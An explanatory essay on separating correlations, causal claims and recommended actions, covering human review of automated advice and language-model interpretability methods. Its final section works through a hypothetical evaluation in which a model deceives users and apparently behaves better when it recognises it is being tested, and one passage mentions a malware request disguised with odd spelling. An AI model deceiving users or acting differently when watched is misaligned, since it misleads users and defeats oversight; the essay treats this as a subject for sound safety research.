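If honest and dishonest shippers write "machine parts" equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the label shouldn't change an analyst's mind about what the boxes contain. Suppose a sniffer dog reacts to the boxes, and it is nine times as likely to react to boxes with drugs as to boxes without them. An analyst who thought drugs were 50% likely should raise her estimate to 90%, and one who thought they were 1% likely should raise hers to about 8%.

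*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes an explanation tool based on the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried the tool used it successfully to answer questions, but they struggled with the prior probabilities of the classes. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need well-designed tutorials. The study built on work by Kaur and others, who had argued that evaluations should consider how well people understand the principles behind a tool as well as how they use it.

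### Checking the graph but not the road

People can also check the reasoning in a recommendation and miss that it concerns the wrong thing. Morar (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, tested this with a simplified traffic manager's job. The computer suggested whether to raise, lower or keep the rate at which traffic lights let cars from a slip road onto a motorway. The screen had four panels, including a graph of traffic density and rate. Participants had to accept a suggestion only if it followed from the graph and all four panels referred to the same slip road, identified by its number. Both conditions held in 8 of the 32 trials.

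Three professional traffic managers answered 97% to 100% of the trials correctly. Three of the 16 students did equally well. The other 13 scored lower and had most trouble when the suggestion followed from the graph but the panels referred to different slip roads. They answered only about one in eight of these trials correctly, although the instructions had told them to compare the numbers. In Baber and colleagues' terms, they tested the computer's reason for its suggestion without first checking that everyone was looking at the same situation.

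Morar recorded the eye movements of seven students, five of them from the weaker group. The weaker students also looked at nearly all the panels in most trials, but they spent a much larger share of their time on the graph. They evidently looked at numbers without comparing them. Morar suggests that they may have stopped searching once the suggestion and the graph agreed, as medical diagnosticians sometimes do after finding the first sign of disease. The students had only two practice trials and typically decided within about five seconds, so people with more training might do better, as the three professionals did.

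In a second experiment, *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017) had people give a decision and a reason for it, with advice from a computer that was correct 25% or 81% of the time. Participants ignored the unreliable computer's advice and relied on their own judgement, but they tended to accept the more reliable computer's advice even when it was wrong. Participants were especially likely to miss that the computer had misread the graph when it also recommended the wrong slip road.

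People still did better than the computer, deciding correctly 87–96% of the time in all conditions, while the better computer alone would have scored 81%. Out of 100 decisions with that computer, they must therefore have corrected at least 6 of its 19 errors, but may have got as many as 13 wrong. Baber and colleagues consider a reliability just above 80% especially awkward because the user has to examine each recommendation closely, which she wouldn't need to do if the computer were perfect or plainly unreliable.

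One possible remedy is to ask for the user's answer before showing her the computer's. Morar and Baber report that the order of the answers affected performance, but Morar's thesis, which presents a version of the same experiment, reports that it didn't. Both report that performance depended on how much detail people had to give about their decisions.

Another remedy is a threshold below which people should always check. In CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves*, Baber reports a result from his team's model of human decision making. In the absence of other sources, the best strategy was to accept an AI system's recommendation only when its confidence exceeded 94%. This can't be the right threshold for every job. If a check always finds the error, accepting a recommendation unchecked is worthwhile when

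(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a check

where p is the probability that the recommendation is right. The threshold is 94% if a check costs 6% as much as an error, and 99.9% if it costs a thousandth as much. A system's stated confidence can also be higher than p. If the 81% computer claimed to be 95% sure of everything, its advice would always pass.

### Refusing to recommend

Some experts challenge an explanation by declining to act on it. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues interviewed eight business process specialists, four of whom also had expertise in machine learning. In one scenario, a model predicted whether patients with fractures would recover quickly. Participants saw three kinds of plot, including a bar chart of Shapley values, and had to say what they would do next, for example whether they would prescribe rehabilitation.

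One of the machine-learning experts refused to do some of these tasks. For a young patient with a good prognosis, the expert noted that youth had contributed to the prediction and called this a correlation. The expert added that, from general knowledge, youth probably does help people recover, but still saw no basis for a recommendation. This answer keeps the three levels separate. The plot supports the correlation, medical knowledge supports the causal belief, and neither gives the doctor an action to take, because no one can change the patient's age.

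Other machine-learning experts did make recommendations but hedged them. One stressed that a good outcome wasn't guaranteed, and another offered only a suggestion for a medical expert to consider. The four participants without machine-learning expertise gave clearer advice. One of them thought that rehabilitation should be general practice. Another was less sure how to interpret rehabilitation's contribution of −0.15 for a patient who hadn't had any, and asked whether prescribing it would change the figure to +0.85, a question that can't be answered from a chart of Shapley values.

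The scenario gave good reason for caution because every patient who had surgery also had to have rehabilitation afterwards. If surgeons operate mainly on the worst fractures, patients with rehabilitation will tend to recover slowly even if rehabilitation helps them. Four of the experts said their choice might depend on the severity of the case, which wasn't in the data, and one of them explicitly warned of an unrecorded confounder.

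Rizzi and colleagues found no sign that machine-learning experts' extra scrutiny affected the quality of their decisions. But correlation plots can't show which treatment would work, so it is unclear what the correct decision was, and the refusal may have been the best answer. The researchers also chose invented scenarios partly to keep participants' knowledge of a real workplace from influencing the results, but in practice that knowledge is an analyst's main means of challenging a causal claim.

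Seven of the eight participants combined information from several plots, often to confirm a decision. These plots were a poor source of confirmation because they all described the same model or its training data, and an unrecorded confounder could distort them all in the same way. Suppose a finding is four times as likely if a belief is true as if it is false. It would raise the probability of the belief from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 94%. But if a second plot only shows the first finding in another form, the probability should stay at 80%.

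Six participants also wanted to consider the cost of an action before recommending it. In a second scenario, about closing bank accounts, they would make a risk assessment compulsory only after considering its cost. A person can challenge the action policy in this way while accepting everything the plots show.

An interface can help with this kind of challenge by making goals visible. *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (*Ergonomics*, 2024) presents an interface in which users state their preferences and compare them with those behind a computer's recommendation. After a user trial, the researchers believed that users could understand how their preferences influence the recommendations and how the computer's preferences might differ. This conclusion doesn't show that users made better choices or would notice a factual error.

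Differences over preferences are often easier to resolve than differences over facts. Baber gives the example of a service that recommends the film *Highlander 2* to someone who doesn't want to see it. The user can reject the film or edit the criteria until it suggests something better. A traffic manager, by contrast, can't make two slip roads the same by changing her preferences. Baber's other example, a system that gives health advice, could do more harm because it may push the user to change her habits instead of adapting to her. She then needs to be able to dispute the outcome it treats as best as well as its medical claims.

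### Peer review and audit trails

Intelligence analysts often have to convince colleagues before anyone acts on their conclusions. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues asked six experienced UK defence intelligence analysts to describe a memorable task from start to finish. The analysts worked on subjects such as cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups.

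The analysts' checks covered every level. They worked out the right question to answer, which affects what the analysis can be used for. They assessed how credible a hypothesis was and how much confidence it deserved. Colleagues argued against their hypotheses to check whether anything was missing. The finished product stated the underlying judgements and any caveats, and included an audit trail back to the source reports. Four of the six analysts described each practice, but it was a different four each time.

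An audit trail lets a later reader challenge the situation model. For example, if an assessment lists the reports behind its claim that smugglers are using the Exmouth route, the reader can discover that two of them describe the same yacht. The interviews don't show how often such checks catch an error. The analysts chose which tasks to describe, a single researcher coded their answers, and nobody compared the analysts' conclusions with what turned out to be true.

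Hepenstal and colleagues warn that automation could weaken these checks. A program that extracts names and places from reports would save analysts a lot of the reading that teaches them what is normal in their field, which they need to know to notice anything unusual. In the smuggling case, an analyst who has read hundreds of shipping reports has a good idea of how often honest shippers describe the same boxes inconsistently. Without that knowledge, she couldn't estimate how likely the evidence would be if her suspicion were false.

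### What tradecraft standards require

Intelligence services have written some of these habits into standards. The Iraq war strongly influenced the British ones. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements before the war didn't properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. The review called for assessments that separate confirmed facts, interpretations and speculation, and for a culture that encourages challenge. Under Britain's Common Analytical Standards, analysis should now be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish source information from their own assumptions and judgements.

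These distinctions, such as that between fact and judgement, concern how well the evidence supports a statement, while Baber and colleagues' levels concern what it claims. For example, a laboratory can confirm that a box holds powder, and an analyst can only speculate that two reports mention the same box, but both statements are about features. A report could therefore follow the standards and still present a correlation as a cause if it labels the causal claim as a judgement but gives only the correlation as evidence. To prevent this, the writer would have to state the type of claim as well as her confidence in it.

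The line between causal belief and action policy is clearer, because analysts write the assessment and senior officials or ministers decide what to do. This makes it easier to accept an assessment but reject a proposed action based on it. It also means that those who decide may know little about how analysts reached the assessment.

AI makes this harder when one model's output becomes another's input. Hughes and colleagues point out that the result may then combine sources of very different reliability, so an analyst can't easily tell fact from the model's inference. For language models, they say analysts need accurate citations to verify the information. They also recommend national guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to tell decision-makers that an assessment used AI. Decision-makers would get an account that non-specialists can follow, with technical details on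 request.

The recommendations draw on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed election security using invented classifier outputs. Decision-makers were more willing to trust AI findings when other intelligence that they could interpret supported those findings. This is sensible if the other source is independent, but the agreement adds little if an analyst wrote the supporting report after seeing the classifier's output. Manual corroboration can also take so long that it cancels out the time AI saves.

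Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Hepenstal and colleagues tested whether standards improve judgement, which would have required comparing assessments written with and without the standards against known outcomes. Butler's findings are a good reason to want such standards, but they don't show that the standards work. Dstl explains that tests are difficult in this field because researchers rarely know what would have happened if someone had made another decision, and because there are often too few military analysts available for a statistically meaningful experiment. Its staff tried to use structured experiments to measure the effect of AI on analysts' work, but found the experiments less helpful than they had hoped.

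These obstacles are smaller for puzzles, where researchers know the answer and can plant errors for analysts to find. Morar's first experiment was such a test. The students had a short, explicit rule to compare the slip-road numbers, but 13 of the 16 often failed to apply it, which suggests that written rules alone are not enough. Morar suggests making users acknowledge a mismatch before they continue, or placing related information together so that it is easier to see. One of the officials interviewed by Hughes and colleagues similarly wanted "meaningful bumps in the road" that would give people time to question a machine's output.

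## Can the three levels be separated in explanations of language models?

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Someone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer can examine the numbers it computed along the way or ask the model to explain its answer. Both kinds of explanation can mix clusters, causal beliefs and advice. As with simpler models, a researcher can test causal claims about the model by changing its input, or its internal numbers if she has access to them, and running it again.

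### Directions that stand for concepts

At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. A single number in the list is usually hard to interpret because it is high in several unrelated kinds of text. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. For an activation h and a direction w, the score is

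h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

A linear probe learns such a direction from labelled examples. To find one for baseball, a researcher collects texts about baseball and texts about other things and records the model's activations, h, on each. A program then adjusts the weights, w, until 1/(1 + e^(−h·w)) is close to 1 for the baseball texts and close to 0 for the others. If the probe also works on new texts, it supports the cluster claim that high scores in this direction and talk of baseball occur together. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction to produce its output.

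As with two correlated inputs, the probe may rely on a number that rises and falls with talk of baseball but that later layers do not use. Changing that number would not affect what the model writes, however accurate the probe is.

A probe can also be accurate because it cancels out something irrelevant. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is high when a text is about baseball or informal, and the second is high only when it is informal. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first. A researcher who adds the probe's direction to an activation to make the model write more about baseball also lowers the second number, which may change the tone of the text. The simpler difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation of the other texts from that of the baseball texts. If both sets are equally informal, the averages differ only in the first number. The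 resulting direction detects baseball less cleanly than the probe, but adding it leaves the second number unchanged.

For both methods, the researcher has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that translates an activation x into a much longer list z of internal features, and then back:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

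‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term penalises differences between the activation and its reconstruction x̂, and the second counts the active internal features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 internal features, only about ten of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own row in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

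To label an internal feature, a person or another language model reads texts in which it is active and looks for what the texts share. The label is a cluster claim, so it needs the same checks as any other cluster. Jørgensen and Hansen cite one study in which a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the dataset, and another in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Even experts can misread a feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) mistook a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 for a detector of all sums that end in 5. They could catch such mistakes because they had plotted features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for a topic such as baseball can't be checked this thoroughly, because nobody can list every text about baseball.

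### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well methods that detect a concept can also control it. They used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the detection task, each method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, some of which use a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

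In the steering task, they added the method's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

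| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
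| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

The probe detects concepts as well as any method but is among the worst at steering. Difference in means detects equally well and steers more than twice as well. This may be because probes work partly by cancelling out irrelevant information, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. In the two autoencoder rows, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples, but steering became slightly worse, so better evidence for the cluster claim didn't strengthen the causal claim.

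Detection based on word counts scored 0.914 without access to the model's activations. A high detection score can therefore mean that the concept is easy to recognise in the text, while revealing little about the model.

But a low steering score doesn't prove that the model ignores a direction. Adding a lot of the direction can make the answer incoherent, which lowers the score even if the model uses it. The label may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically generated labels for internal features, and acknowledge that these labels are skewed towards single words and miss more abstract concepts.

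Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on this weakness using labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded features with little estimated influence on the output as well as rare tags, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then held each remaining feature at a high value while the model answered instructions. On several forums, the autoencoders now came close to LoRA, although prompting still did better.

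Leaving out the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference. Features chosen by correlation alone mostly caused the model to write about the topic, which surprised the researchers because correlation doesn't guarantee this. The result is encouraging for anyone hoping to find causes inside a model by first looking for strong clusters. But it concerns the best matches, while *AxBench* sampled its concepts from an existing list. The tags were also simpler than the old labels, and prompting improved with them too. A user who picks a labelled feature from a public list still has to test it.

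For someone who just wants a poem about baseball, asking the model for one works better than steering and doesn't require access to the activations. Neither study shows steering to be the obvious way to change what a model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### From Dallas to Austin

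To explain an answer, researchers want to know how features affect each other as well as how each one affects the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

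The researchers used the method that Ameisen and colleagues describe. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within each token. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which reproduces their outputs using internal features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

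For a particular text, a program then draws a graph with an arrow from feature s to feature t of strength

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activity of s, and w is the weight of the connection from s to t. The input to t is the sum of its incoming arrows, and t becomes active if this sum exceeds a threshold. The program keeps only the features and arrows with the most influence on the answer.

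The graph is still too large to read, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". In the Dallas example, one supernode contains features for Texas, another contains features for capitals, and a third contains features that make the model output the name of a capital. Features can also be grouped for reasons other than shared meaning. In a text where the model has to form an acronym, the researchers group three features for the word "digital" only because the word begins with D.

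Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. They chose groups according to the claim they wanted to illustrate and left readers to judge whether the groups made sense. They did not measure whether two researchers would form the same groups. A group that works for one text may be absent from another. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve texts that the model continues with "during", and no feature was active in all of them.

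In the Dallas graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and the Texas and capital groups together lead to "Austin". A shortcut also bypasses the intermediate step. At this point the graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the substitute. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the groups inside the original model. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results.

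| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas group | Texas features weaken; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the capital group | "Say a capital" features weaken; Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" group | The model's continuation is no longer a capital |
| Replace the Texas group with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. The researchers took the California features from a similar text about Oakland, so they could predict the new answer. If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features with the California ones should not have produced the capital of California. The result supports the causal belief that the Texas group affects the answer, but the shortcut may also contribute.

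How strongly researchers suppress a group affects what the test shows. In an invented example, "say Austin" becomes active if its input exceeds 1. It receives 2.0 from the Texas group, 1.2 from the capital group and 0.6 through the shortcut, for a total of 3.8. Removing the Texas group leaves 1.8, so "say Austin" stays active. Reversing the group's sign, so that it contributes −2.0, lowers the total to −0.2 and turns "say Austin" off. The Anthropic researchers used such reversals or stronger ones. These tests can show that a group has influence, but the answer might have survived if the researchers had only removed the group.

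Some of the agreement between the graph and the test is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

An explanation that fits the result of one intervention can fail on another, as an arithmetic example shows. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If that explanation were right, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. The tests support separate paths for the last digit and the size, but the second result contradicts the idea that the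 model adds the remaining digit to itself.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it shows that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the first. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the B in the question. It didn't show how the model had picked the right year.

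A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this step in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, so they could list the pairs that contribute most. In the question about the war, the important pairs involved features for correct answers. When they weakened these features at option B and strengthened them at A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. The method still doesn't automatically show why the model didn't attend to other tokens.

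The tests by Kamath and colleagues also show why someone who removes one component and sees no change could wrongly conclude that it had no role. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later just "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by attending to the earlier name. To prevent this prediction, they had to intervene on 3–10% of the attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. When they kept the other heads fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that other heads take over when one stops.

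The graph also has "error nodes" for the part of the activations that the substitute fails to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes or trace them further back. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

Inactive features are missing too, although their inactivity may explain the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers had to compare texts about Michael Jordan with texts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

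Ameisen and colleagues measured the fit between the substitute and the original in several ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Substitute predicts the same next token | 50% of test texts (18-layer research model) |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs | About 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |
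| Similarity between the effects of a change in substitute and original, one layer later | About 0.8 (1 means the same direction) |

The 50% figure applies to relatively hard cases, since the researchers left out tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. Differences in the effects of a change grow considerably as the change passes through more layers, so the graph is more reliable for nearby features than for long chains.

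For a single text, the researchers add error nodes, which make the substitute's output identical to the original's. This match is not evidence that the graph is correct, because the error nodes contain whatever the features missed. Even a substitute without error nodes could reach the right output in a different way. On a text about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may leave out steps the original model takes.

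The published examples are also the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. They describe their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim to know how common those mechanisms are. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since worked together to replicate and extend the research.

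### Finding a fact and changing it

A correct causal belief about a model may still be a poor guide to changing it. An earlier study shows this for facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined causal tracing, a method for finding the layers where a model stores a fact. It begins with a text such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, for which the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few layers and checked how far the probability recovered:

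tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, activations restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

A large effect means that the restored activations carry information about the answer. Engineers had used such results to decide which layer to edit to replace a fact, reasonably assuming that they should change the fact where the model stores it.

Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly. They used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If the assumption were right, edits should succeed most where tracing locates the fact. In layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success,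 the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. The average success score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every layer the researchers tried except the last. Most of the difference between layers must therefore come from the last one, leaving little variation among the others for tracing to predict. But the high scores are also evidence against the assumption, since edits succeeded in layers where tracing had found little of the fact. The researchers got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets.

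Another editing task was designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. The edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise. In this task, tracing results were related to editing success, but choosing a fixed layer in the early to middle part of the model still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Tracing and editing are different interventions. Tracing restores an activation once, in a run with a damaged input, while an edit changes the weights and so affects every later run. Causal claims about the two interventions can both be true of the same layer, just as asthma can lower the death rate in hospital and raise it at home.

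Before editing a model, an engineer needs to consider side effects and alternatives as well as which layer to edit. If she changes the country the model associates with Paris, the model may also start to give the wrong country for Marseille, so Hase and colleagues also scored edits for this kind of side effect. She may also have an easier option, such as putting the correct fact in the prompt. Comparing these options is part of the action policy, and it requires more information than a map of where the model stores facts.

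### A model's written reasons

Most people who use a language model can't see its activations, but they can ask for its reasons, and the reply often reads like a thoughtful colleague's. Suppose a doctor gives a model the record of an 80-year-old with pneumonia, fever and low blood oxygen, and the model advises admitting the patient because of the fever and the oxygen level. The advice and its reasons contain several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

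| Claim | Level | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients with low oxygen die more often | Cluster | Patient records |
| Treating low oxygen in hospital improves survival | Causal belief about patients | A trial or another test of treatment |
| The low oxygen reading made the model say "admit" | Causal belief about the model | Changing the reading and running the model again |
| The doctor should admit this patient | Action policy | The effects, costs and alternatives |

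A textbook can confirm the medicine without showing that the oxygen level affected the model's answer.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and points out that a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Researchers rarely have a true account of the reasoning to compare an explanation with. Companies also keep many models private, which rules out methods that need access to the model's internals. Researchers therefore tend to test explanations by changing the input and observing the output.

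In a hypothetical test of the pneumonia advice, the doctor changes one fact at a time and runs the model 100 times on each version because its answers may vary between runs.

| Version of the record | "Admit" out of 100 | Did the model give this fact as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | – |
| Normal oxygen | 40 | Yes |
| Aged 40 instead of 80 | 50 | No |
| No fever | 88 | Yes |

The oxygen level mattered, as the model's explanation implied, but the explanation left out age, which changed the answer almost as much, and included fever, which barely changed it. A doctor who thinks the advice doesn't depend on age might rely on it for younger patients, and one who thinks it depends on fever might wait for the fever to fall before asking again.

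*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this idea to three language models and two sets of questions. It compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts that appear in its explanations. This shows both how unfaithful an explanation is and in what ways, which is more useful to the doctor than one overall score because leaving out age and adding fever would mislead her in different ways.

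A model can also generate the changed input for the test. A researcher might ask a model that has classified a film review as negative to rewrite the review so that it would classify it as positive. The researcher then gives the new version to the model in a separate session and checks whether the classification changes. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used self-consistency checks on counterfactual explanations like this one, and on explanations that list or remove the important words. They found that faithfulness varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task, so they advise against trusting such explanations in general.

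Tests that change only the input show which facts affect the answer, but not how the model uses them. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it explains its answer by writing that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento", but this would also happen if the model had memorised a capital for every city and never identified the state. Only an intervention on the model's intermediate steps, such as replacing its Texas features with California ones, can distinguish these two possibilities.

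A model asked to add 36 and 59 could write that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Since this procedure always gives the right sum, trying other numbers would not refute the explanation as long as the model kept answering correctly. The paths that Ameisen and colleagues found inside the model are evidence that it does something else.

### Using internal features in a safety decision

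Internal features may reveal problems that neither the outputs nor the written reasons show. Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods can sometimes find worrying steps in a model's reasoning that aren't clear from its responses. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know about such steps, but would also need to know what they justify.

Suppose a developer gives a new model 1,000 tasks in which it could gain something by deceiving the user, and it deceives the user in 10 of them. Researchers find an internal feature that is active in texts that look like tests, and suspect that the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. The claim that the feature is active during the tests is only a cluster claim, since the feature may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

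The researchers therefore suppress the feature and run the tasks again.

| Change to the model | Deceptive answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Suppress the "looks like a test" feature | 60 |
| Suppress random features equally strongly | 12 |

The last row is needed because any large change to the activations can make a model behave oddly. Random features have almost no effect, so the increase from 10 to 60 probably has something to do with this feature in particular. The researchers should still read the 60 answers to check that they are deceptive and not just confused.

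This result would justify not relying on the original 1% as evidence that the model is safe. It wouldn't show that 6% of answers to real users will be deceptive, because suppressing the feature may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Nor would it show that the developer should retrain the model to weaken the feature. Retraining is a different intervention, and it might only make the model worse at recognising tests, or it might change how often the model deceives people. The developer would have to try it and compare the result with other options, such as delaying the release or restricting what the model can do.

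If suppressing the feature had left the number at 10, the developer would have learned less, because the model might still recognise tests through other features, just as other attention heads seemed to take over in the "Aunt Sally" example. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 both date from 2024, so a developer would have to check again whether these methods find the important features in a current model.
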